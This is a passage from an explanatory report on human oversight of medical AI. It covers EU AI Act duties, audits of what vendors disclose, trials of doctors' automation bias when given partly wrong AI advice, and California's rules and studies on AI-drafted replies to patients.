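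If the maker does include the warning, it goes to the hospital, perhaps to the purchasing department. The technicians who install the software may never see it, and may set the system to analyse every chest X-ray. Article 26 makes the hospital responsible for preventing this, but someone there has to read the warning in the manual and set up an age filter.

Without an age filter, a seven-year-old's X-ray appears on the radiologist's screen with the heart outlined and the words "enlarged heart". The age limit is in a document behind the help menu, and the document's wording can also be hard to understand. Clinicians interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* complained about developers' jargon and suggested using statistical terms that doctors already know, such as false positives.

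Even a radiologist who reads the warning may not know what to do with it. "Not validated" means that evidence is missing, so the radiologist can't tell from it whether the software is likely to miss enlarged hearts in children or report too many. "Gives more false alarms in younger children" would be much more useful, but the maker can write this only if somebody has tested the software on children.

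A better solution is for the software to read the patient's date of birth and withhold its result if the patient is under 18 or the date is missing. Article 14 allows for this kind of built-in measure, which works even if nobody at the hospital reads the manual. But the maker can build the filter only if it has recognised the age limit.

### What makers disclose

*How AI should be used in radiology* examined the statements of intended use for 139 radiology AI products on sale in Europe in 2022 and checked them for six items: the medical condition, the body part, the patients, the users, the setting and how the product works. Only 7 statements included all six, and 78 included three or fewer. The body part appeared in 115 statements, but the intended patients appeared in only 29.

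These statements may make the industry look better than it is, because they came from vendors that responded to the researchers' request, and the vendors of another 46 products did not. On the other hand, most of the 139 products had certification under an older directive. Of the 32 certified under the current Medical Device Regulation, 10 (31%) named the intended patients, compared with 19 (18%) of the other 107. Details missing from the statements could have been elsewhere in the full instructions, which the audit did not assess.

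Another 13 statements contained disclaimers that contradicted the product's claims. One chest X-ray tool listed suspected findings and marked their locations, but its statement ruled out use as a diagnostic device or to help plan a patient's care. Once Article 26 applies, a hospital will have to follow such instructions and could hardly use the tool for the job it was built to do.

Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, examined what the public can find out about 14 radiology products in a medium-to-high risk class. They searched the vendors' websites, open-access papers with a company co-author and the EU's device database, then scored each product on 55 questions about its purpose, development, ethics, testing and limits. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the available points, with a median of 29.1%. The public material specified the input and output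 of all 14 products at least partly, and included some performance results for 10. It included any information on demographic groups the product had not been validated for, or similar limits, for only 4 products, and any on potential harm for only 1.

One researcher did the scoring and spent at most ten minutes on each vendor's website, so the researcher may have missed some published information. A product with a low score could still comply with Article 13, which requires makers to inform deployers, not the public. But low scores do mean that a clinician comparing products before a purchase would often find little information about them.

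US audits have found similar gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the demographic characteristics of study patients were missing for 95.5% of devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that fewer than a fifth of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 had complete figures for how often they detect a condition and how often they correctly rule it out.

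A device's label can also allow a use that lacks supporting evidence. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* describes 149 US devices with labels that allow use in children. The makers of 28 had included children in the validation data, the makers of 22 had used only adults, and there was no such information for the other 99.

### Whether anyone reads the instructions

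There is less evidence about what happens after a maker provides the information. Clinicians currently lack training programmes, time and relevant information from manufacturers, according to *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*. Short fact sheets could help with the lack of time. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label explaining how and when clinicians should and should not use a model's output. Similar documents, often called model cards, are still not widely used.

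Long instructions are useful only if readers can find the information they need. *Transparency in healthcare AI* (2026) studied this problem with a survey. Participants saw common concerns about medical AI, such as whether there are patients for whom a device is not recommended, and chose the section of the instructions most likely to address each one. After finding the right section, a reader must still understand it and remember it when it applies, for example when a child's X-ray appears.

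Studies that ask people what they think of a label provide weaker evidence. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, about 1,340 people rated AI labels designed for patients. About 65% agreed that the label gave all the information they needed, while 27% found it too mentally demanding to read. A more convincing study would give radiologists the instructions, then a week later show them a child's X-ray with the software's result and record whether they disregard the result.

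Makers could run such a study before selling the product. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* reviews proposals for reform, including one to write a list of required information into device law and have specialised health professionals evaluate that information when the product is assessed. Reviewers with clinical experience would be more likely than engineers to notice that a manual doesn't mention children.

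### Can people do what Article 14 asks?

Critics object that the Act relies on human oversight without evidence that people can provide it. Johannes Walter of the ZEW economic research institute says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea". He points out that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because it isn't always clear how the model reached them.

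The wording on automation bias is especially open to this criticism. Knowing that alerts could be wrong did little to protect the students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues. A maker might try to meet the awareness requirement with a paragraph in the manual. The Act also gives this task to the maker, although the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour. It could give a well-trained overseer full authority to reject the output but only twenty seconds per image.

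Defenders can reply that Article 14 mainly places demands on makers. If competent people can't oversee a tool effectively, the maker has failed to meet the requirement and can't simply blame the radiologist. The Act also has separate requirements for risk management and accuracy, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after these are applied. This approach is fairer than holding the clinician solely responsible, as the Australian Psychological Society does.

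The reply is convincing for the parts of Article 14 that an inspector can check, such as whether a user can reject a result or stop the system. It is less convincing about noticing errors, because the article doesn't say how many errors people must catch for oversight to count as effective. The unfinished standards could require makers to test how many planted errors people catch. Until the standards bodies publish them, nobody can say how demanding Article 14 will be in practice.

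The Act does set a specific procedure in one area, the remote identification of people, for example by matching faces from a camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. If each person wrongly confirmed half the false matches, independently of the other, only a quarter would get through. The real benefit would be smaller, because two people who see the same convincing output will often make the same mistake. The Act has no similar rule for diagnosis. Few hospitals have enough radiologists to check every image twice, but hospitals could require a second opinion when an AI finding would lead to surgery.

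## A trial of doctors trained to question AI

The EU's duty of AI literacy assumes that people who know how AI fails will use it more safely. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors who then received partly wrong advice from an LLM still scored well below those who received its normal advice.

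### Six vignettes with three planted errors

The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 doctors. Doctors with only provisional registration could take part, according to *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, DecenTrialz's copy of the registry entry, so some participants may have been recent graduates. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could use ordinary medical resources as well as recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed.

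The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to two groups of 22. One group could choose to consult GPT-4o's unaltered advice, and the other could consult advice that contained deliberate errors for three of the six vignettes. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted the advice.

According to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors were scored on listing three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, choosing the most likely one, and proposing up to three next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each doctor had been offered.

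| Measure | Unaltered advice | Advice wrong in three of six vignettes | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

In the preprint, the 95% confidence interval for the 14-point gap was 8.3 to 19.7, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The raw gap is the difference between the two groups' averages. The adjusted gap differs from it because trials of this kind usually estimate the difference with a statistical model that accounts for differences in doctors' ability and often in the vignettes' difficulty. With only 22 doctors per group, chance can easily put the stronger doctors in one group. The mix of vignettes can also differ between groups if some doctors run out of time.

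For example, suppose doctors normally score 90% on easy vignettes and 60% on hard ones, and wrong advice lowers every score by 14 points. A group that gets normal advice and answers equal numbers of easy and hard vignettes averages 75%. If the group that gets wrong advice gives 58% of its answers to easy vignettes, it averages 63.4%. The raw gap is then 11.6 points, even though wrong advice lowers scores by 14 points on both kinds of vignette.

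Even the adjusted gap is probably smaller than the average loss when a doctor read a wrong recommendation, because half the advice in that group was sound. If the sound half did no harm, the loss on the other three vignettes averaged 28 points. If the 30% of doctors who never consulted GPT-4o also lost nothing, the rest lost an average of about 40 points on those vignettes. These figures are rough because the doctors who chose to consult it may have differed from those who didn't.

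### What the trial leaves unmeasured

All 44 doctors had taken a course, so the trial can't show whether training helped. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 25. To find out, researchers would need to split both trained and untrained doctors into those given sound advice and those given partly wrong advice. Training would be successful if it reduced the loss from wrong advice without reducing the gain from sound advice.

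Such a trial would have to be large. If Qazi and colleagues had added 44 untrained doctors, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' losses would have been about 8 points. With a margin that wide, the trial could not have reliably detected the effect of training that halves a 14-point loss.

The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't measure the net effect of the tool. Another trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, included one. Its 58 doctors, all trained in using LLMs, averaged 71.4% with an LLM and 42.6% without, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Subtracting the first trial's 14 points from this 27.5 wouldn't reliably show whether AI would still help these doctors if half its advice were wrong, because the doctors, vignettes or grading probably differed too much between the trials.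 Trained doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% in the first trial and 71.4% in the second.

That trial doesn't measure the benefit of training either, because the doctors without an LLM had taken the course too. Some researchers compare it with an earlier US trial of doctors who received no such course. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 25 doctors GPT-4 and another 25 only conventional resources. Median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that LLMs may help more when doctors also receive AI training. This is plausible, but the Pakistani doctors had far more room to improve, since they scored 42.6% without AI, compared with 74% for the US doctors.

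### Would any wrong information have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that any wrong information would harm doctors' reasoning. This is a fair criticism of the trial's registration, which treats a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. Researchers could isolate that bias by giving two groups of doctors the same wrong advice, telling one group it came from an AI and the other it came from a senior colleague. If both groups' scores fell by 14 points, the harm would have little to do with automation.

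Following the advice may have been reasonable. A doctor who believes that GPT-4o is right nine times in ten has good reason to take its advice seriously, and would not have expected errors in half the vignettes. The trial therefore shows that wrong advice does harm, but not that the doctors trusted the AI more than its usual accuracy justified.

The reply does much less to defend human oversight as a safeguard. These doctors could check the advice against the patient's details and other references, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. It doesn't help a misdiagnosed patient that a textbook would have misled the doctor too. A faulty model can also repeat the same mistake in thousands of clinics, while a colleague's mistake usually affects only that colleague's patients.

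*Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises Rodman and Zwaan's wider view that researchers should ask whether a doctor and an AI together reason better than the doctor alone. That is a sensible question about a tool's value, but the answer depends on how often the tool is wrong. Trials with planted errors are still useful for estimating how much each error worsens performance.

### Experience and warning lights

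Clinical experience might protect doctors from wrong AI suggestions better than a short course does, though only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

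Another approach is to warn doctors as they read the advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this on 72 AI-trained doctors given recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six vignettes. The warning had two parts. A general cue told doctors how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and a cue specific to each case showed an accuracy rating and a traffic light, which the researchers derived from the ratings of three LLMs from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

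The warnings evidently had a benefit beyond that of the training, though the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general cue. The warnings may also work less well outside an experiment, because other LLMs can probably spot an error that a researcher has planted in one model's answer more easily than a mistake they would have made themselves.

A red light is also less likely to be justified when errors are rare. Suppose the light turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. If half the advice is wrong, 90% of red lights are justified. If only 2% is wrong, 1,000 recommendations produce 18 justified red lights and 98 false alarms, and busy doctors will probably start to ignore the red lights.

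### A tool that was seldom wrong

Qazi and colleagues needed many errors to see how doctors respond to them, but a tool in use should make far fewer. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a more accurate tool, which classifies digital images of lung tissue. Eight pathologists at a hospital in Guangzhou, China, diagnosed the same 658 cases with and without the AI's predicted label on screen, with a four-week break in between. The researchers randomised which condition came first. Across 5,264 pairs of diagnoses, accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it.

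The AI's label was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted diagnoses (2.3%). The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong label in 93 of those 120 (77.5%). That rate probably overstates automation bias, because in 81 of the 93 the same pathologist also got the case wrong without AI. Pathologists were right without AI in only 34 of the 120. They kept the correct diagnosis in 22 of these and adopted the AI's mistake in 12.

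The AI led pathologists to abandon a correct diagnosis in about 0.2% of all diagnoses, but in 35% of the cases where they were initially right and the AI was wrong. The physicians who used CORA, the dermatology assistant, abandoned correct answers at the same 35% rate when it was wrong. The pathologists did so much less often overall because their tool was rarely wrong, not because they were better at resisting its mistakes.

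The 35% is uncertain because the 120 wrong labels come from just 15 cases, each seen by all eight pathologists. Some of the 12 changes from right to wrong might also have happened without any AI, since pathologists made another 20 such changes when the AI's label was correct.

The two trials can be combined in a rough estimate of how harm depends on a tool's error rate. In the pathology trial, one wrong label in ten led a correct reader astray. In the trial with planted errors, each wrong recommendation cost an average of about 28 points on its vignette. If these rates stayed the same as the tool improved or got worse, the harm would look like this:

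| Share of AI output that is wrong | Correct pathologists led astray, per 1,000 diagnoses | Average loss in the vignette trial |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 2.3 (observed) | 0.6 points |
| 10% | 10 | 2.8 points |
| 50% | 50 | 14 points (observed) |

The estimates of 10 and 50 are probably too low. The pathology AI made most of its mistakes on hard cases, which only 28% of unaided readings got right, compared with 83% across all cases. A worse AI would also make mistakes on easy cases, where more pathologists would have been right without it and could be misled. The 0.6-point figure may also be too low, because people tend to check less carefully when errors are rare. Still, the AI's accuracy makes a very large difference. Halving the number of wrong recommendations would protect as many patients as training that halved the harm from each one.

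### Should the doctor or the AI go first?

Cooper and colleagues advise psychologists to form their own view before consulting a model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested both orders with 70 US doctors and a version of GPT-4 they had instructed to collaborate. In one group, doctors read the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, they answered first, gave their answers to the AI and then revised them. The system also compared the doctor's analysis with its own, listing points of agreement, disagreement and criticism.

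Doctors averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctors went first, compared with 75% using only conventional resources. The 3-point difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. But doctors scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first.

This result doesn't refute the advice to think first, because the trial contained no planted errors. Although reading the AI's analysis first helps when the analysis is good, it could be a serious disadvantage when the analysis is bad. The trial does include some evidence of harm. Among doctors who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they consulted the AI, though they rose in 52.

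The AI also didn't always give an independent second opinion, although Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. They compared 29 cases in which the AI had seen the doctor's three diagnoses with 29 in which it had not. The AI's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the first group and 3% of the second. An AI that repeats the doctor's ideas is less likely to point out what the doctor has missed.

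Doctors could still think first without influencing the AI if they wrote down their diagnosis and withheld it until the AI had finished its own analysis. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other.

Some of the 7-point gain for doctors who went first may have come from having a second look, because Everett and colleagues used those doctors' initial answers as the baseline without AI. But the trial used the same vignettes and scoring as Goh and colleagues, whose doctors had gained almost nothing from an ordinary version of GPT-4. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the improvement, which is a likely explanation, though their doctors were also more used to LLMs than those in the earlier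 trial.

### When review makes the result worse

In four of these trials, the AI alone scored higher than the doctors who used it, although a qualified reviewer should in theory make AI output more accurate.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US doctors with GPT-4 (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| AI-trained doctors in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above doctors with AI |
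| US doctors with the collaborative GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Pathologists in China | 83.2% | 91.7% | 97.7% |

The difference was not statistically significant for the collaborative GPT-4. In the pathology trial, the AI alone would have made 120 errors, but the pathologists who used it made 438. They gave the correct diagnosis in 26 of the 120 cases where the AI was wrong, and a wrong one in 344 (6.7%) of the 5,144 where it was right. Since they corrected 26 errors, they could have improved on the AI only by wrongly overruling fewer than 26 of its correct labels, or about 0.5%.

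Most of these errors came from too little trust in the AI. In 324 cases the pathologist was wrong without the AI and remained wrong after seeing the correct label. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a similar finding from a study of 227 radiologists. AI help did not improve their accuracy on average because they gave its output too little weight. According to Medical Economics, people often override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and highly trained experts do so the most.

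This complicates the case for training doctors to question AI. The pathologists made 473 corrections after seeing a correct label and only 12 harmful changes after seeing a wrong one. A course that prevented all 12 harmful changes would still increase total errors if it made pathologists reject more than 12 of the 473 corrections, about one in forty. Teaching general suspicion could easily do this. A good course would have to teach doctors which outputs to doubt, and the best amount of doubt depends on the tool.

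One reply to the objection is that doctors with AI should be compared with doctors alone. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that this comparison is the relevant one for clinical practice and fits the legal requirement for human oversight. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite meta-analyses in which clinicians with LLMs outperform clinicians alone on average for several diagnostic measures, though with substantial risks of bias. This comparison can help a hospital decide whether to give its doctors a tool, but to decide whether a doctor should check every output, the hospital also needs to know how the tool performs without one.

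These tests also favour the AI. Like the questions for CORA, the vignettes already contained facts that a doctor would normally have to gather. The pathologists had to choose from a few categories using one type of image, without the extra stains they could order in practice. Their hospital had also supplied much of the data used to develop the AI. The scores for AI alone therefore don't show that it could safely replace a doctor, and trials in routine care, such as those in Kenya and Sweden, are a better guide to what happens to patients. But stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the gap on written cases may now be wider.

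Patients still have reason to want an accountable doctor in charge, but accountability doesn't require the doctor to review every output in the same way. Pranav Rajpurkar, who presented the radiology study at the symposium, proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure.

The pathology trial offers some support for dividing the work like this. Guo and colleagues sorted the cases into three groups by the AI's confidence, which the pathologists had not seen. All 120 of the AI's wrong labels were in the least confident group. In the other two groups, the AI was always right, but the pathologists using it were wrong about 190 times. If the AI had decided those cases alone and the pathologists had kept the rest, total errors would have fallen from 438 to about 250. Using the AI alone for every case would have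 reduced errors to 120, but pathologists would have had no chance to catch its mistakes.

This is weak evidence for removing the reviewer because it includes only 15 misclassified cases, and an AI's accuracy can drop on new patients. The same AI predicts whether lung cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its score fell from 0.975 in development to 0.849 in later patients at the same hospital. A hospital that accepted an AI's high-confidence labels without review would need pathologists to keep checking a random sample of those cases before seeing the AI's label.

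## AI-drafted replies to patients

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), in force since 1 January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) to create messages to patients about their health. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for contacting a person. Neither is required if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message.

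The disclaimer goes at the top of a letter or email, stays on screen throughout an online chat or video, and comes at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments or bills don't need one. The clinic doesn't need the patient's consent, whereas Illinois requires consent before a therapist uses AI on a recorded session. AB 3030 doesn't seem to cover a psychologist's or counsellor's private practice unless it counts as a clinic, because the only offices the law covers are physicians' offices.

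Wrigley's *California AB 3030* reports that facilities and clinics that break the law may face civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, while physicians answer to the state's medical boards. Sending a labelled message without review may soon be allowed in fewer cases, because an unreviewed message that diagnosed a patient could well break AB 1979, California's new ban on AI independently doing licensed professionals' work. Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026) says the ban starts on 1 January 2027.

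### How review replaced the label

In April 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024) gave the bill's purpose as enabling patients to "apply an appropriate degree of skepticism" to what they were told. The committee's earlier draft of the bill would have required even provider-reviewed written messages to state that AI had generated them and that a human had reviewed them. The June amendments replaced this double label with the exemption, which the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) lists among the changes.

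The state's hospital and medical associations were neutral on the amended bill. Writing on their behalf, Farouk and Soares (2024) acknowledged that patients want to know whether a message came from their doctor or from AI. But under the amended bill, patients don't find this out if a clinician has reviewed the draft.

A sensible argument for the exemption is that it gives clinics a reason to check messages. A check can stop a wrong message from going out, whereas a label only warns the recipient. Doctors also sign letters that colleagues have drafted, usually without mentioning it. But like the Illinois Act on therapy, AB 3030 doesn't define review. A provider who skimmed a draft for five seconds could claim to have read and reviewed it, and the provider doesn't have to be the doctor the patient wrote to. Metnick, a lawyer at Sheppard Mullin, advises health care organisations to keep review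 from becoming a "rubber stamp" and mentions the concern that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security.

Patients can't tell whether a doctor wrote an unlabelled message, carefully checked an AI draft, skimmed the draft or (illegally) never opened it. The Medical Board of California (2026) notes that the Medical Practice Act, which governs physicians, doesn't require them to tell patients that they use AI either. So once a provider has reviewed a message, the protection AB 3030 gives the patient depends on how well the provider reviewed it.

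California has also left open how far a clinic can blame a reviewer who misses an error. AB 2575, one of the bills Newsom vetoed in September 2026, addressed this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026) analyses the April version, which would have barred a defendant that had developed or used an AI tool from arguing that a health worker's failure to override it ended the defendant's own liability. State law already stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Without AB 2575, a clinic can still try to shift the blame to the doctor who approved the draft.

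### Twenty doctors and four wrong drafts

In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors review such drafts. They showed 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies, which the doctors could edit before "sending" them. Four of the replies contained significant errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

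- a mistake in the name of a medicine;
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 doctors missed two thirds of the wrong drafts on average, and only one dealt with all four. For each wrong draft, 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal adequately with the error, and 7 to 9 (35% to 45%) sent the reply unedited.

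These counts imply that for each error, at least four doctors edited the draft and still left the error in. A clinic therefore can't assume that a message is safe just because its software logged a doctor's edits. The doctor may have only shortened a sentence or softened the tone.

Only 5 of the 20 doctors flagged the advice about stomach viruses, which is harder to fault than a wrong medicine name because it would be right for many vomiting children. A careful reader can find a wrong name in the draft itself, but to see the problem with this advice, the doctor has to go back to the parent's message and consider what else could cause the symptoms.

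Of the 20 doctors, 19 nevertheless found the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them, 15 considered them safe to use and 14 considered them accurate. Since only one doctor had dealt with all four errors, at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had let at least one error through. A hospital that relied on a staff survey to judge whether its drafting tool was safe could easily be wrong.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Errors should be rarer than 4 in 18 in ordinary use, which could make doctors even less vigilant. But no real patient was at risk in the study, and a doctor who knew the child might have thought harder. We also don't know how many doctors would have overlooked the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves, so the drafts may not have caused all the misses that the doctors' review failed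 to prevent.

### How often staff use the drafts

In routine practice, clinicians leave most AI drafts unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the software logs of 75 health care professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts overall. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined the prompts that generated them, with the clearest improvement among physicians.

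The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. The 19.4% is therefore probably a share of the replies that staff sent. If it were a share of all drafts, staff would have used AI for almost every reply. On this reading, staff sent about 200 replies for every 1,000 messages and used a draft in about 39 of them. The other 960 or so drafts were of little use, but staff still had to read or scroll past them.

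NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that turnaround was 6.76% faster with AI drafts, or about 20 seconds per message. The mental effort of reviewing the drafts may cancel out this gain.

Other health systems have had similar results. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, report that clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts overall in three trials with real patient messages. In the trial with 17.5% use, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing, roughly one in seven of those they used. In the trial with 20% use, the drafts saved no measurable time, but clinicians' scores for workload and exhaustion improved. In a fourth trial, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time replying, and their replies were longer.

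*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts. It reports that clinicians in real clinics used few of the drafts, edited nearly all of those they used, and did not consistently save time. Many still felt less burdened, perhaps because starting from an imperfect draft is less tiring than starting from a blank screen, even if it takes as long.

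### Why low use doesn't prove careful review

Even if clinicians discard four drafts in five, they may still trust AI too much, because they can reject a draft without checking its medical content. In the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians complained that drafts were inaccurate, but also that they were irrelevant, had an overly nice tone or focused too much on booking a visit. A doctor notices an awkward tone in seconds, but if a draft reads well and seems to answer the question, the same doctor may approve it as readily as the doctors in the simulation did.

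The New York logs record how often staff use a draft, while Biro and colleagues measured how often doctors miss an error in the drafts they review. Low use reduces the number of AI errors that can reach patients, but it doesn't make doctors better at finding errors in the drafts they do use.

The number of dangerous AI-drafted replies that reach patients depends heavily on how often clinicians use the drafts. Hu and colleagues report that in a 2024 study of 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts risked severe harm or death. Mass General Brigham, whose researchers ran the study, adds that 58% of the drafts were acceptable without editing. Newer models should do better, so suppose that 2% of drafts are dangerous. If clinicians use drafts for 194 of every 1,000 replies and miss two thirds of the dangerous ones, roughly two or three dangerous replies reach patients.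 If they use drafts for 80% of replies and review them no better, about 11 do.

This assumes that clinicians are equally likely to use dangerous drafts and sound ones. They probably discard some dangerous drafts for being obviously wrong, which would lower both figures. But a dangerous draft can be short, clear and friendly, such as one that tells a worried parent about stomach viruses.

Logs can also understate how much drafts influence replies. A doctor might read in a draft that a child probably has a virus, dislike the wording and write a shorter reply with the same conclusion. The log would show that the doctor didn't use the draft, although the draft may have led them to the wrong diagnosis.

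Clinicians are likely to use AI-drafted replies more as the drafts improve, continuing the rise in the American Medical Association's surveys. A hospital that is reassured by low use should therefore test its reviewers before use grows.

### What clinicians would have to change

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much work AI drafts leave for clinicians. It used 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care staff at a rural US health system, which doesn't allow the tested models to handle live messages. An LLM compared each draft with a clinician's actual reply and worked out what the clinician would have to add or delete. No clinician edited a draft for the study, but the LLM's judgements matched human experts' 96% of the time.

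The comparison gives two numbers. Precision (*p*) is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, and recall (*r*) is the share of the clinician's own reply that the draft already contains. Seegmiller and colleagues combine them into a single score:

*F* = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

A score of 1 means the draft needs no changes, and 0 means it contains nothing useful. The best commercial model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing what good replies contain, had a precision of 20% and a recall of 43%. The clinician would have to delete four fifths of its draft and then write more than half of the reply. Its average score was 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as 26% less editing. That figure treats deleting and adding as equal work, although deleting a sentence is usually quicker than writing one.

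A draft can score low without being wrong. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it saved only 24% of the editing. By this measure, the best model was about as useful as a colleague, and much of the remaining editing would come from differences in style and judgement between clinicians. These differences may also partly explain the low use of drafts.

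The drafts also differed from clinicians' replies in a way that matters more for safety. Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how often different kinds of content appeared in clinicians' replies and in drafts from small models that a hospital could run on its own computers.

| Content of the reply | Clinicians | Models without adaptation | Models trained on clinicians' priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
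| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |

The unadapted models usually offered an assessment and a plan, while clinicians more often asked for information first. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux who wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

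A missing question is particularly hard for a reviewer to notice because every sentence in the draft can be correct. In the earlier trimethoprim example, a question about other medicines might have prompted the patient to mention the methotrexate. The right-hand column of the table suggests developers can train models to ask such questions much more often, but the study doesn't show whether the models ask the right ones.

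Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, guesses that a draft substantially helps doctors only if they edit less than 30% of it. If they have to edit 75%, he thinks writing the reply from scratch may be quicker. The best models in the study left roughly that much to edit, but AI companies have since released stronger ones. The researchers have yet to measure how long clinicians spend editing.

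Seegmiller and colleagues also suggest replacing some draft text with prompts about what to cover, especially where clinicians disagree about what to write. For example, software could remind a doctor to consider explaining what the patient should do if the symptoms get worse. The doctor would then have to think about the answer instead of approving a finished paragraph. Clinicians might miss fewer errors this way, but they would also lose some of the relief they report from having a draft.

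### What a label does to satisfaction

If reviewers miss many errors, clinics have more reason to tell patients that AI wrote the draft. But they may worry that disclosure will make patients dislike the message. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in late 2023 with 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in North Carolina (*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, 2025).

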